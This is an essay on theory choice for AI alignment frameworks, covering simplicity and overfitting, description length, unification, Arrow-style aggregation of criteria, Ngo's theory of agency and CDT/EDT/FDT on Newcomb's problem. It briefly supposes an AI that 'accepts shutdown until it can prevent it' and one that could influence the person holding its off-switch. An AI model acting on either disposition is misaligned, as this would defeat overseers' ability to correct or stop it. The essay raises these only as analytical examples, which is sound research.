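If a scale's readings scatter around the true weight, a simple curve through them will average out much of the scatter, but if the scale adds two kilograms to every reading, every curve that fits the readings, including the simplest, will be two kilograms too high. McIntyre's objection is strong because Williamson himself compares shared rules of thumb to a hidden source of systematic error in a repeatable experiment. He also cites growing evidence that philosophers and lay people mostly make the same judgements about imagined cases, which makes individual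 mistakes less worrying and shared ones more so.

Simplicity can still help if the bias affects only some cases. Suppose the scale is accurate up to 50 kilograms and reads too high above that. A straight line fitted to the lighter weights will miss all the heavier ones in the same direction, which gives someone a reason to inspect the scale. A more flexible curve would fit the faulty readings and hide the problem. Williamson prefers rigid theories for a similar reason, because mistaken data stand out against them.

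Shared errors also change the earlier calculation. If the two judgements that A fails to match came from the same rule of thumb, so that they are either both right or both wrong, then one mistake is enough to explain both mismatches, and B's advantage at e = 0.1 falls from 6.3 bits to 3.2. But the same rule might also have produced many of the 18 judgements that A does match, in which case A's good fit is partly agreement with a bias. We can't detect this from a framework's fit or length. We would need other evidence, such as psychological experiments on how people reach their judgements, or formal models that show what else a framework implies.

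The book has drawn other objections. Greco (2025), *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, a review that shares the book's title, calls Williamson a paradigmatic bullet biter, someone who accepts strange consequences for the sake of a simple theory. One such consequence is that a single hair separates being bald from not being bald. Greco also points out a tension with Williamson's earlier view that our evidence consists of what we know and therefore cannot be false. In the new book, Williamson calls judgements about cases "data", though some of them are false. A commenter on Leiter (2025), *Williamson “the bullet-biter”*, a post on the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, doubts that a distinction between data, which can be false, and evidence, which cannot, plays a real role in science or everyday life.

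The two positions are consistent, as another reader remarks. Evidence in Williamson's sense is all true, so a correct theory has to fit all of it. But we cannot always tell which of our judgements belong to the evidence, so trying to fit all of them is risky.

A third reader objects that a theory of a word's meaning should explain stable patterns in how people use the word, so the theorist has no right to treat such a pattern as a mistake. This reader is less sure that the same is true in metaphysics. The objection applies to some alignment frameworks more than others. If a definition of agency is meant to capture what people mean by "agent", and people consistently refuse to call thermostats agents, that is good evidence against a definition that includes them. Usage matters much less if the definition is meant to identify systems that might resist shutdown.

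Modern AI seems to be a counterexample to the warning about adjustable parts. Dubova, Ross, Shiffrin and colleagues (2025) reassess the preference for simple models in light of the surprising success of models with more parameters than data points. Williamson answers that these systems learn from vast and mostly accurate data, and that people judge them by their predictions. A system trained on human judgements about imagined cases might predict further judgements very well, but it would also reproduce the mistaken ones. Williamson's answer seems right when the aim is to find out which judgements are true, but it is weaker when the aim is only to predict what people will accept.

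### Frameworks that fit equally well

When two frameworks agree on every tested case, neither fits those cases better. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they give to that evidence. If both give it the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A preference for the simpler framework must then come from the starting probabilities, so it needs a justification other than the tested cases.

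Tested cases that both frameworks match can still favour one of them if the other was tuned to fit. Suppose framework C has no adjustable parts and matches every tested case, while framework D has an adjustable part with eight possible settings, only one of which matches. If the settings were equally likely beforehand, D had a 1/8 probability of matching, while C was certain to match. The tested cases therefore favour C by 8 to 1, or 3 bits, even though D now fits them just as well. If the two frameworks were equally probable before the tests, C now has a probability of 8/9. If four of the eight settings matched, C's advantage would be only 2 to 1. If D's supporters had fixed the right setting in advance for some independent reason, C would have no advantage.

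To apply this, we have to know which parts people tuned, and the finished framework doesn't always show that. Norton takes a model with two adjustable parameters, finds the best value of the second, then writes down a "new" model with that value fixed. The new model fits exactly as well with one fewer parameter, so the Akaike criterion favours it. Only someone who knows where the value came from can see that this is a trick. We need the same care with a framework that its supporters have left incomplete, such as FDT, which lacks an agreed rule for when two procedures count as the same.

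A framework can have adjustable parts that are not numbers. Williamson imagines someone looking from a distance at an unmarked clock face with a single hand, who knows only roughly where the hand is pointing. Some philosophers hold that whenever you know something, you also know that you know it. Williamson shows that to preserve this principle in a formal model of the case, we have to treat some parts of the dial differently from others, for instance by dividing it into segments. Nothing about the clock determines where the segments should begin, so the modeller must also choose their position.

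Philosophers can disagree about whether part of a theory is adjustable at all. Truthmaker semantics explains a sentence's meaning by the states of affairs that would make it true and those that would make it false. Williamson objects that specifying these two sets separately gives the theory an unnecessary degree of freedom. Fine, who developed the theory, defends it in *Comments on Timothy Williamson’s ‘Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy’* (2026). He suggests that for the simplest sentences, a fixed relation of exclusion between states can determine which states make a sentence false. For example, a patch's being red excludes its being green, so its being red makes "this patch is green" false. This relation is a constant, like the speed of light, so no one can vary it to suit the data. Fine adds that Williamson's preferred theory also needs a constant, the set of all possible worlds.

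In his *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson replies that a constant still leaves room for adjustment if we don't know its value. A physicist might explain one awkward result after another by supposing that space has further tiny dimensions, even though the true number of dimensions is fixed. The eight settings suggest that a constant adds no flexibility if independent evidence fixes it, as measurements fix the speed of light, but that it should count as an adjustable part if people choose its value because it gives the right verdicts, even if they call it a constant.

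### Dependence on language

Description length is easier to apply to ties, because it provides starting probabilities without requiring us to know who tuned what. If each bit halves the probability, a framework that is 5 bits shorter than its rival starts with odds of 32 to 1 in its favor. But length depends on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which we can define as "green if first examined before the year 2100, and blue otherwise". "All emeralds are green" is shorter in English than the full statement that all emeralds are grue, but in a language that has basic words for "grue" and its opposite "bleen", "green" would need a longer definition that includes a date.

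The same thing can happen with hypotheses about an AI system. "It accepts shutdown" is shorter in English than "it accepts shutdown until it can prevent it", but a language could have a single word for the second disposition. The two hypotheses make the same predictions for every test in which the system cannot prevent shutdown. Choosing a natural language for the comparison does not remove every such difficulty. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that simplicity alone is not enough to infer a system's goals from its behaviour.

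The usual response appeals to a theorem about computer programs. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. For any two general-purpose programming languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

for every x. This is the invariance theorem. It holds because we can write a program in U that runs programs written in V, and another that does the reverse. Putting the right one in front of a program translates it at a fixed cost, so c need be no greater than the length of the longer of the two.

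A constant of a few thousand bits makes little difference for a data set of a billion bits, but decision theories and definitions of agency are much shorter. Suppose one framework takes 200 bits in language U, its rival takes 230, and c is 1,000. The 30-bit gap corresponds to odds of about a billion to one in favor of the first framework in U, yet the theorem allows the rival to be hundreds of bits shorter in language V. Also, no algorithm finds the shortest program in every case, so in practice people compare the shortest descriptions anyone has thought of.

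Counting adjustable parameters depends less on the choice of language than measuring description length does. Scott De Vito objected in 1997 that the Akaike criterion cannot avoid problems like "grue", and Forster answered in 1999 that redescribing a model does not change the number of dimensions in its parameter space. This is true of smooth redescriptions, but Williamson points out that several numbers can in principle be packed into one, for instance by interleaving the digits of 0.25 and 0.71 to get 0.2751. A tiny change in the packed number can then cause a large change in the originals. Raising 0.0999 to 0.1, for example, changes the second number from 0.99 to 0. Akaike's derivation assumes that small changes in a parameter have small effects, which gives us a reason to rule out such encodings, whereas description length gives us no comparable reason to rule out a language.

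A sensible precaution is to compare the frameworks in several languages that their supporters consider reasonable, and to ignore any difference in length that does not appear in all of them. This is a version of Wyeth's demand that arbitrary choices in the definitions should make little difference. Small differences will rarely appear in every language, but a clear one probably will, such as when one framework has a long list of unrelated exceptions and the other has none.

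### Whether simplicity is evidence in philosophy

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure simplicity, we would still need a reason to think that simpler frameworks are more likely to be right. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, examines four accounts of why simplicity matters in empirical science. He tries to apply each to physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and nominalism, the view that there are no abstract objects such as numbers. People often recommend these views because they assume fewer kinds of thing. None of the accounts extends naturally to either view, and Huemer concludes that assuming fewer kinds of thing is typically not evidence for a philosophical position.

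Andrew Brenner takes the opposite view in *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics* (2017). He admits that he knows of no direct argument that simpler metaphysical theories are more likely to be true, but he argues that it would be arbitrary to accept simplicity as a sign of truth in science and reject it in metaphysics. This challenges anyone who thinks that science supports a general preference for simplicity. But someone who accepts only the statistical argument can give a principled reason for treating the two subjects differently, because that argument depends on noise. McIntyre makes roughly this distinction. He finds strong scientific support for simplicity as a guard against noise, but only weak support for the other kind of appeal to simplicity, which he thinks philosophers need.

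*The Perils of Parsimony* (Roche, 2018) rejects even the modest claim that the simpler of two theories is more probable when other things are equal. Norton's explanation of why simplicity so often seems to work is compatible with that view. He denies that any general principle favours simple theories and holds that an appeal to simplicity stands in for particular facts about the subject. We prefer "roughly 12:00" for the bus because we know traffic varies from day to day. If we learned that three drivers with different habits took turns on the route, the three-day cycle would become a reasonable guess, although its description would be no shorter.

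The cake puzzle fits this account. The reason to prefer the cubic rule is that a fourth flat cut can pass through at most seven of the eight pieces. Anyone who knows this doesn't need to compare the lengths of the formulas.

On Norton's view, a supporter of the simpler alignment framework can look for evidence that the things it leaves out are absent. Suppose one model of corrigibility treats the off-switch as a device that either works or does not, and another includes ways in which the system could influence the person holding it. The first is simpler by all three measures. If engineers have good evidence that the system has no way to influence that person, the evidence justifies leaving the extra parts out. Without such evidence, the simpler model is still easier to analyse and check for mistakes, but its simplicity gives them no reason to believe that the influence is absent.

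## Unification, and what to do when the criteria conflict

The case for counting unification as evidence is stronger than the case for counting breadth or simplicity. If two facts are a coincidence under one framework but follow from a single source under another, the facts themselves favour the second. To use this argument, we need to know what counts as a single source and how strongly the connection supports the framework.

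### Counting facts and counting patterns

The philosopher Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena we have to accept as given. For example, the kinetic theory of gases treats a gas as molecules that obey Newtonian mechanics. From that assumption physicists can derive both how a gas's pressure changes with its volume and how fast different gases diffuse, instead of having to accept these as separate laws.

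Phenomena are hard to count because we can join any two laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman therefore treated two claims as independent if someone could have good enough grounds to accept one but not the other. Philip Kitcher objected in 1976 that Friedman's formal definition ruled out many good explanations that draw on several independent laws.

In 1981 Kitcher suggested counting patterns of derivation instead. A pattern is a template for an argument, with blanks and instructions for filling them. Newtonian physicists use one template for planets, pendulums and cannonballs. They list the forces on the body, set their sum equal to mass times acceleration, and solve for the motion. On Kitcher's account, the best explanations belong to the set of derivations that yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. But a single pattern could yield every conclusion: "God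 wants X to be the case, and whatever God wants is the case, so X." Kitcher excludes it by also requiring patterns to be stringent, meaning that the instructions must limit what can go in the blanks. Some accounts of agency risk failing this requirement. If they let us attribute any goal to anything, we can explain a rock's behaviour by saying that its goal is to stay where it is.

Friedman and Kitcher wanted to understand explanation, and neither of their ways of counting gives a reason to think a more unified theory is more likely to be true.

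### Facts that bear on one another

Wayne Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003) proposes a measure that does connect unification with probability. On his account, a hypothesis unifies two facts to the extent that assuming it makes one fact more informative about the other. For example, Mars takes 1.88 years to travel round the zodiac, and it appears to reverse direction every 2.14 years. In a Sun-centred system the reversal happens when the Earth overtakes Mars, so we can calculate the second figure from the first: 1.88/(1.88 − 1) ≈ 2.14. In the simplest Earth-centred system, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre moves round a larger one, and an astronomer has to set the speed of each circle separately, so knowing the first figure doesn't help to predict the second.

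The information that two facts carry about each other, in bits, is

I(e₁, e₂) = log₂ [P(e₁ and e₂) / (P(e₁) P(e₂))],

which is zero if the facts are independent. To find how far a hypothesis h unifies them, we calculate this quantity on the assumption that h is true and subtract its value without that assumption. Call the difference U. It follows from Bayes' theorem that

support from both facts = support from e₁ + support from e₂ + U,

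where support is the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the probability of h.

Suppose two facts each have a probability of 0.5, whether or not h is true. If h is true, they always occur together, so the probability of both is 0.5. If h is false, they are independent, so the probability of both is 0.25. Neither fact alone is evidence about h, but together they double its odds, for instance from 1:9 to 2:9. The result changes slightly if the facts are independent given all our background beliefs, which include some chance that h is true. U is then exactly 1 bit and the probability of h doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2, so its odds rise to 1:4. The two results are almost the same for hypotheses that start out very improbable.

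Marc Lange objected in 2004 that a hypothesis can make facts informative about one another without explaining them. His example was Einstein's 1905 hypothesis that light comes in quanta. Lange held that the evidence supported this hypothesis better than it supported the rival hypothesis that light behaves, by coincidence, as if it came in quanta. Yet both hypotheses make the same facts informative about one another.

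Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, replies with an example about two identical sequences of ten coin tosses. One hypothesis is that someone tossed one fair coin ten times and reported the results twice. A second is that someone tossed two fair coins separately, ten times each. A third, the coincidence hypothesis, is that there were two coins and their results happened to match. The match favours both the one-coin and coincidence hypotheses over the two-coin hypothesis by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. But the coincidence hypothesis started with only 1/1,024 of the probability of the two-coin hypothesis, so the match only makes the two equally probable. If the one-coin and two-coin hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the one-coin hypothesis now has a probability of about 0.999 and the coincidence hypothesis about 0.001. Lange is right that the coincidence hypothesis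 is less credible, but that is because it was so improbable to begin with.

Myrvold concludes that tracing phenomena to a common origin does not in itself add support to a hypothesis. Suppose a patient has two symptoms, and either one disease or a pair of diseases could have caused them. The symptoms are equally likely either way. If each of the three diseases affects one person in a thousand and the pair occur independently, the single disease is a thousand times as probable as the pair. If the single disease instead affects one person in ten million, the pair is ten times as probable as the single disease.

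This reply is convincing to anyone who accepts Bayes' theorem as the standard. In *Putting explanation back into “inference to the best explanation”*, Lange argues against one common strategy for fitting explanatory quality into a Bayesian framework. In *Unification and predictive accuracy*, Forster agrees that Myrvold has captured an important feature of unified theories but thinks we understand its value better in terms of predictive accuracy. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid object in *Unification and Surprise* that Myrvold's notion of evidence is too narrow because it leaves out observations beyond a theory's intended domain.

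A fully specified theory may imply every fact in question with certainty, and then no fact can make another more probable. Myrvold therefore compares theories with some numbers left blank, such as the Sun-centred system without the planets' periods. Alignment frameworks usually give definite verdicts, so to apply Myrvold's measure to them, we also have to compare unfinished versions.

Suppose we define an agent as anything that becomes at least t% easier to predict when an observer attributes a goal to it, but we haven't fixed t and consider every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. If attributing a goal makes a company 30% easier to predict and a thermostat 5%, the company has a 30% chance of counting as an agent. If we then learn that the thermostat counts, t must be 5 or less, so the company certainly counts. A definition that listed agents one by one would not link the two verdicts in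 this way. But the link supports the unfinished definition only if people can settle both verdicts by a standard that supporters of rival definitions accept, and people still dispute whether companies and thermostats are agents.

### Shared language and shared explanation

A framework can bring facts together by providing a language for describing them all. This is useful, but it does not make one fact evidence about another. Myrvold illustrates the difference with Newton's work on gravity. Suppose we assume only that a planet's acceleration toward the Sun depends in some way on its distance. Every candidate law fits this assumption, and if we have no reason to favour some laws over others, we cannot use the behaviour of Mars to infer anything about the force at Jupiter's distance.

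Now suppose the acceleration is proportional to r^λ, where r is the distance and λ is the same for all the planets. Newton showed that if a nearly circular orbit turns by p degrees in each revolution, then

λ = 1/(p/360 + 1)² − 3.

The planets' orbits hardly turn, so p is close to 0 and λ is close to −2. A planet's period is therefore proportional to its distance to the power 3/2, as Kepler had found. If λ were −1, each orbit would turn backward by about 105 degrees per revolution, and the period would be proportional to the distance itself. So if a single power law holds for all the planets, the orientation of one planet's orbit is evidence about the periods of all the others.

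We can test any proposed unification by asking whether, if we adopt it, learning one verdict should change our confidence in another. If a notation can express all four combinations of two yes-or-no verdicts and makes none more likely than the others, learning the first verdict leaves the second at 50%. A theory that allows only two yeses or two noes lets us infer the second verdict from the first with certainty.

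CDT and EDT both use expected value. Researchers can also draw both theories as mechanised causal graphs, which include an agent's decision rule as a variable. A common notation helps us find where rival theories differ and check whether they are the same theory, but it isn't evidence for any of them.

### Ngo's scale-free theory of agency

In 2025 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposed looking for a scale-free theory of agency, which would apply equally to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. He started from two existing theories. In the first, expected utility maximisation, an agent assigns probabilities to what might be true and utilities to outcomes, and acts to maximise expected utility. The second, active inference, comes from neuroscience and describes an agent that constantly predicts its own observations. When a prediction conflicts with an observation,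 the agent can revise the prediction or act to make it come true. A goal is a prediction so rigid that acting to make it true is easier than revising it.

Ngo treats expected-utility maximisation as a special case of active inference. An active-inference agent's goals take the form of probabilities for outcomes, and we can interpret the logarithm of each probability as a utility. If an agent's goals give a warm room a probability of 0.8 and a cold room 0.2, the warm room's utility is higher by log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2. If we ignore the value of gathering information, the agent maximises expected utility. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) makes a similar claim, and adds that active inference includes the principles of Bayesian experimental design, the theory of choosing informative experiments.

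The translation works in reverse too. Given any utilities for a finite set of outcomes, we can make each outcome's probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Taking base-2 logarithms then returns the original utilities plus a constant, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. An active-inference agent can therefore have any goals that a utility maximiser can have, at least over finitely many outcomes. In this respect active inference provides a shared language, but the special-case result rules out no set of goals. Learning that an agent wants a warm room therefore tells us no more about its other goals than it did before.

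Other parts of the theory could provide a shared explanation. Ngo thinks agents build their beliefs and goals from the same concepts, so a change in the concepts changes both. If so, evidence that an AI system has revised its picture of the world is also evidence that its goals may have shifted. Standard expected-utility theory makes no such connection. Engineers often make a system explore by adding a bonus to its rewards, which they can set at any level. According to *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, active inference balances exploration and reward without such a bonus. We should then be able to learn something about how an agent pursues its goals from how it explores.

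Scale-freedom would connect far more facts, because observations of companies would become evidence about the insides of minds, and this also makes it easier to refute. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) simulated active-inference agents playing games with one another. Such agents act to minimise their expected free energy, which is roughly how far they expect outcomes to be from those they prefer, plus how ambiguous they expect their observations to be. The paper found that a group of these agents does not necessarily minimise expected free energy as a whole, so a rule that describes individuals may not describe the group they form. Evolution gives another reason for doubt. An animal's cells generally survive or die together, while members of a community often do not, so the individual may be a special level.

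Ngo thinks that active inference treats one level as special, because its agents cooperate internally and deal strategically only with outsiders. He would model an agent as a coalition of subagents that trade in a prediction market to form beliefs, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. He conjectures that several expected-utility maximisers bargaining over how to make joint decisions would often arrive at something like this arrangement. A proof would provide a shared explanation, since facts about bargaining would then bear on facts about minds. Ngo describes the work so far as vague and tentative.

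Critics object that agents who merge should end up acting as a single maximiser. They argue that two parties should choose a merger on the Pareto frontier, where neither can do better without the other doing worse, because otherwise they pass up a possible gain. If the parties have the same beliefs and can randomise between options, every merger on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so they should build one agent that maximises that sum.

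For example, suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten cakes, and each one's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get. Equal weights give them five cakes each, while counting Alice's utility double gives her eight and Bob two. The result is less appealing if their utilities equal the number of cakes, because unequal weights then give one person all the cakes, and equal weights leave the merged agent indifferent among all divisions, so a tiny bribe could sway it. The critics answer that Alice and Bob could first toss a coin to decide whose utility the agent will maximise, which gives each of them an expected five cakes.

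Ngo replies that whoever loses the toss will want to break the agreement, and that both parties have an incentive to lie about their utilities beforehand. People who can't verify each other's goals may sensibly accept some inefficiency to keep some power, as citizens of democracies do. One suggested remedy is for the parties to build a successor together and inspect its code, but Ngo points out that this fails if the code is a neural network that nobody can interpret. The critics' argument is sound given its assumptions, so the dispute is about whether agents can verify goals and enforce agreements. If future AI systems can do both, expected-utility theory would already cover their coalitions as well as the individual systems.

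### Criteria that go in a circle

A framework that unifies well may still be narrow or complicated. Suppose three frameworks match every tested case, and we rank them by each criterion.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Unification | C | A | B |

Suppose framework A beats B on breadth and unification, B beats C on breadth and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and unification. A majority vote among the three criteria then ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. If we compare two frameworks and then compare the winner with the third, the result depends on which pair we compare first. C wins if we start with A and B, A wins if we start with B and C, and B wins if we start with C and A.

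Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that the problem is not confined to majority voting. He treats each criterion as a voter and applies a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. We want a rule that combines the criteria's rankings into one overall ranking, with ties allowed, and four conditions seem reasonable:

- The rule works however the criteria rank the theories (unrestricted domain).
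- If one theory ranks above another on every criterion, it ranks above it overall (weak Pareto).
- The overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two, and not on how they rank any third theory (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single criterion overrides all the others whenever it ranks one theory above another (non-dictatorship).

If there are at least three theories, no rule satisfies all four conditions. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways to weigh his five criteria and no neutral way to choose among them, but if Okasha is right, there may be no acceptable way at all. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* (2017) replies that this threat disappears if we take seriously the subjective elements Kuhn saw in theory choice.

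Majority rule satisfies all the conditions when there are only two theories, but at least three decision theories are in contention. Asking only for the best theory instead of a full ranking does not help much, because similar theorems apply if we want our choices to be reasonably consistent. We can't always rank overlapping domains by breadth, but Okasha notes that we can treat such pairs as ties and still derive the theorem.

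An empiricist might accept fit to the data as a dictator, ranking theories by fit and using the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha objects that noisy data make a perfect fit undesirable, and that the order of the remaining criteria is unclear. Frameworks that agree on every tested case are already tied on fit, so the choice between them depends on that order. In the table, the first criterion applied determines which framework wins.

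### Measures that we can compare across criteria

Okasha prefers a way out that the economist Amartya Sen developed for social choice, which is to consider how much better one theory is than another on each criterion, not only which is better. Bayes' theorem uses this information when it multiplies each theory's prior probability by the probability the theory gives to the evidence. If two theories have priors of 0.6 and 0.4 and give the evidence probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the first wins by 0.30 to 0.24. If the first theory gave the evidence a probability of only 0.2, the second would win by 0.24 to 0.12, although both criteria would still rank the theories in the same order.

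Sen showed that measuring each criterion more precisely is not enough unless we can also make some comparison between criteria. Comparing percentage changes is sufficient, provided that each measure has a natural zero and no negative values. For example, we could multiply each framework's scores together. A framework with 10% less breadth than its rival and 50% more unification would then win, because its product would be 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 times its rival's. Changing the units of either measure would not affect this result.

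In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, a reply to Okasha's paper of the same main title, Stegenga (2015) argues that scientists rarely have such measures. They can count the adjustable parameters in a statistical model, but when biologists in the 1940s had to decide whether genes consist of protein or DNA, neither theory had any parameters to count. In *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) agrees that his solution is often unavailable, but corrects Stegenga's claim that the criteria must share a scale. Each can have its own, as the percentage example shows.

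Alignment researchers have some measures of this kind, but all have defects. Breadth can be measured as the percentage of the cases relevant to a task that a framework covers, but people must first agree on how much each case matters. Description length has a natural zero, but changing the language can add a constant to it, which alters the percentages. A framework of 230 bits is 15% longer than one of 200 bits, but only 2.5% longer if a new language adds 1,000 bits to each. Myrvold's measure of unification requires probabilities, which rival camps are unlikely to share. A team that has agreed on a task, a language and a set of probabilities can therefore use Sen's way out, but people who disagree about those things can't use it to settle their debate. If the frameworks agree on the probability of every tested case, the Bayesian version also leaves them ranked as their priors ranked them.

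### Morreau's objection to unrestricted domain

The philosopher Michael Morreau argues that Arrow's theorem does not apply to theory choice, because some rankings of theories are impossible and a rule for choosing among theories doesn't need to handle them. Different data might have favoured Ptolemy's theory over Copernicus's. But if Copernicus's theory is simpler, it is necessarily simpler, since a theory's simplicity is part of what makes it that theory.

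Okasha accepts that this is a good criticism of his original argument, but points out that theorists have proved similar impossibility results for many restricted sets of rankings. He discusses the case of two criteria, one with a fixed ranking and one whose ranking can vary. John Weymark showed by example that an acceptable rule exists if neither criterion has ties, although a single criterion still always decides the order of at least one pair among any three theories. Okasha did not know whether an acceptable rule exists when ties are possible.

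The objection seems to hold for alignment frameworks, since their definitions fix both what they apply to and how long they are. If all three rankings in the table are fixed, we need an overall ranking only for that one combination. The ranking A, C, B satisfies the remaining conditions, because no framework beats another on every criterion and no criterion agrees with the overall ranking throughout. Fixing the rankings therefore avoids Arrow's problem. But B, A, C and C, B, A also satisfy the conditions, so Kuhn's problem remains, because the conditions do not favour any framework for first place.

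The rankings can also change with the setting. For example, the two planning frameworks for driverless taxis ranked in one order on breadth in the northern town and in the reverse order in the southern city. Anyone who wants a single rule for many tasks has to allow for such changes.

### Grades instead of rankings

Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, also wants a rule that works for many different choices. He keeps the unrestricted-domain condition but asks scientists for grades, such as Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair and Poor, instead of rankings. Every criterion uses the same scale, but adding or averaging the grades is meaningless. Infinitely many rules then satisfy his counterparts of Arrow's conditions. He recommends Majority Judgment, which ranks theories by their median grade and breaks ties by comparing the grades on either side of the median. This rule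 limits the effect of a single mistaken grade more than averaging points would.

The following grades give the same three rankings as the earlier table.

| Framework | Breadth | Simplicity | Unification | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Fair | Good | Good |
| B | Very Good | Very Good | Fair | Very Good |
| C | Fair | Good | Very Good | Good |

Framework B wins, and A comes second because its highest grade is better than C's. If B's grade for breadth fell to Good, the frameworks would still rank in the same order on every criterion. But all three medians would then be Good, and A would win because of its Excellent grade.

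The result also depends on how much weight each criterion gets. Boyer-Kassem imagines an astronomer around 1600 who gives both Ptolemy and Copernicus a Good for accuracy. Ptolemy gets a Good for consistency with accepted physics and a Fair for simplicity, while Copernicus gets a Bad for consistency and a Very Good for simplicity. With equal weights, Ptolemy wins because his grades are closer together, but if simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins. Two astronomers could therefore follow the same rule and choose different theories because they weight simplicity differently, which is close to what Kuhn had in mind.

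Grades are easier to provide than measurements, and reviewers of grant applications already use them. But the method assumes that a Very Good for breadth is worth as much as a Very Good for simplicity, so it still relies on a comparison across criteria. Rival camps may also give different grades. For example, supporters of updateless decision theory may consider its need for a prior a small flaw, while critics may consider it a serious one. A group must also decide how to combine its members' grades. In one of Boyer-Kassem's examples, three scientists grade two theories on three criteria. The first theory wins if each scientist works out an overall grade before the group combines them, but the second wins if the group first combines its grades for each criterion.

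Alignment researchers can use grades most safely to decide which frameworks to study, since they can change the grades as they learn more. Deciding what to believe is a separate problem. Myrvold complains that the phrase "theory choice" conflates such problems, because a hypothesis can be worth pursuing without being any more credible. A high grade for breadth should not make up for weak evidence that a framework's verdicts are right, but it does if researchers combine all three criteria into one grade and treat that grade as a degree of confidence.

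## Decision theories that agree on ordinary choices

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory (CDT, EDT and FDT) recommend the same option in nearly every choice people face. Writing all three in one notation shows exactly when they agree and which part of each formula makes them differ when they don't.

### Three formulas

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents a decision problem as variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. In Newcomb's problem, the variables are the agent's decision D, the prediction P and the agent's utility U. Each variable also has a mechanism, marked with a tilde, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of the decision, D̃, is the agent's decision rule, such as "always take both boxes". An arrow runs from D̃ to D because the rule produces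 the decision. A second path runs from D̃ through the predictor's mechanism to P because the predictor bases its prediction on that rule.

Each theory tells the agent to pick the option with the highest expected utility, but they calculate it differently:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

Obs stands for whatever the agent has observed before choosing.

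An EDT agent conditions on its decision d, which means it considers what it would believe about the rest of the world if it learned that it had chosen d. In Newcomb's problem, the decision is evidence about the rule, and the rule is evidence about the prediction, so taking one box is evidence that the opaque box is full.

The "do" means that a CDT agent intervenes on its decision, imagining that something outside the diagram sets D to d. This cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, so the decision still changes whatever it causes but no longer gives any information about the rule or the prediction.

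An FDT agent intervenes on the rule, so it imagines a change in everything that depends on the rule, including the prediction. Its formula also leaves out Obs, so the agent looks for the rule that does best on average over everything it might have observed, then follows that rule whatever it observes. MacDermott and colleagues call this updatelessness. In FDT, the arrows stand for logical dependence as well as physical causation, so a change in the rule changes what every copy of the agent's program does, even a copy on another planet.

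### The condition for agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that proposed FDT, show that the three theories agree whenever the act causes every correlation between itself and other variables, apart from its correlation with the decision procedure that produced it. In that case,

E[U | D = d] = E[U | do(D = d)] = E[U | do(D̃ = d)].

Suppose the chance of rain is 40%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 6 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Carrying it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. The decision has no connection with the weather, so the calculation is the same under all three theories.

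If you look at the sky before deciding, your decision becomes correlated with rain that it doesn't cause, because you carry the umbrella on cloudy days. The theories still agree. An EDT agent conditions on both the sky and its decision, and given the sky, its decision is no further evidence of rain. An FDT agent chooses a rule that assigns an act to each kind of sky, and because the rule doesn't influence the sky, the best rule picks the best act for each one. The condition therefore only has to hold for correlations that remain after conditioning on the agent's observations, provided the agent's rule doesn't affect what it observes.

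### Newcomb's problem and the 0.5005 threshold

Newcomb's problem breaks the condition because the prediction correlates with the decision and the decision doesn't cause it. How accurate must the predictor be before this matters? Suppose it is right with probability R, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. For an EDT agent, the expected winnings are

- one box: 1,000,000R
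- both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R).

Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that an EDT agent values taking one box more than taking both when R is above 0.5005. At R = 0.9, one box is worth $900,000 and both are worth $101,000. A CDT agent assigns some probability p to the opaque box being full. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so it takes both whatever R is. CDT and EDT therefore disagree even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. If the larger prize were only ten times the smaller one, the threshold would rise to 0.55.

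Nozick thought that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal expects that many people would still take one. He also stresses that R must be the right probability for you, given everything you know. In a story he discusses, a game-show oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so before choosing she can infer that the opaque box is empty. An EDT agent in her position would also take both boxes, even if the oracle is right about 99% of contestants.

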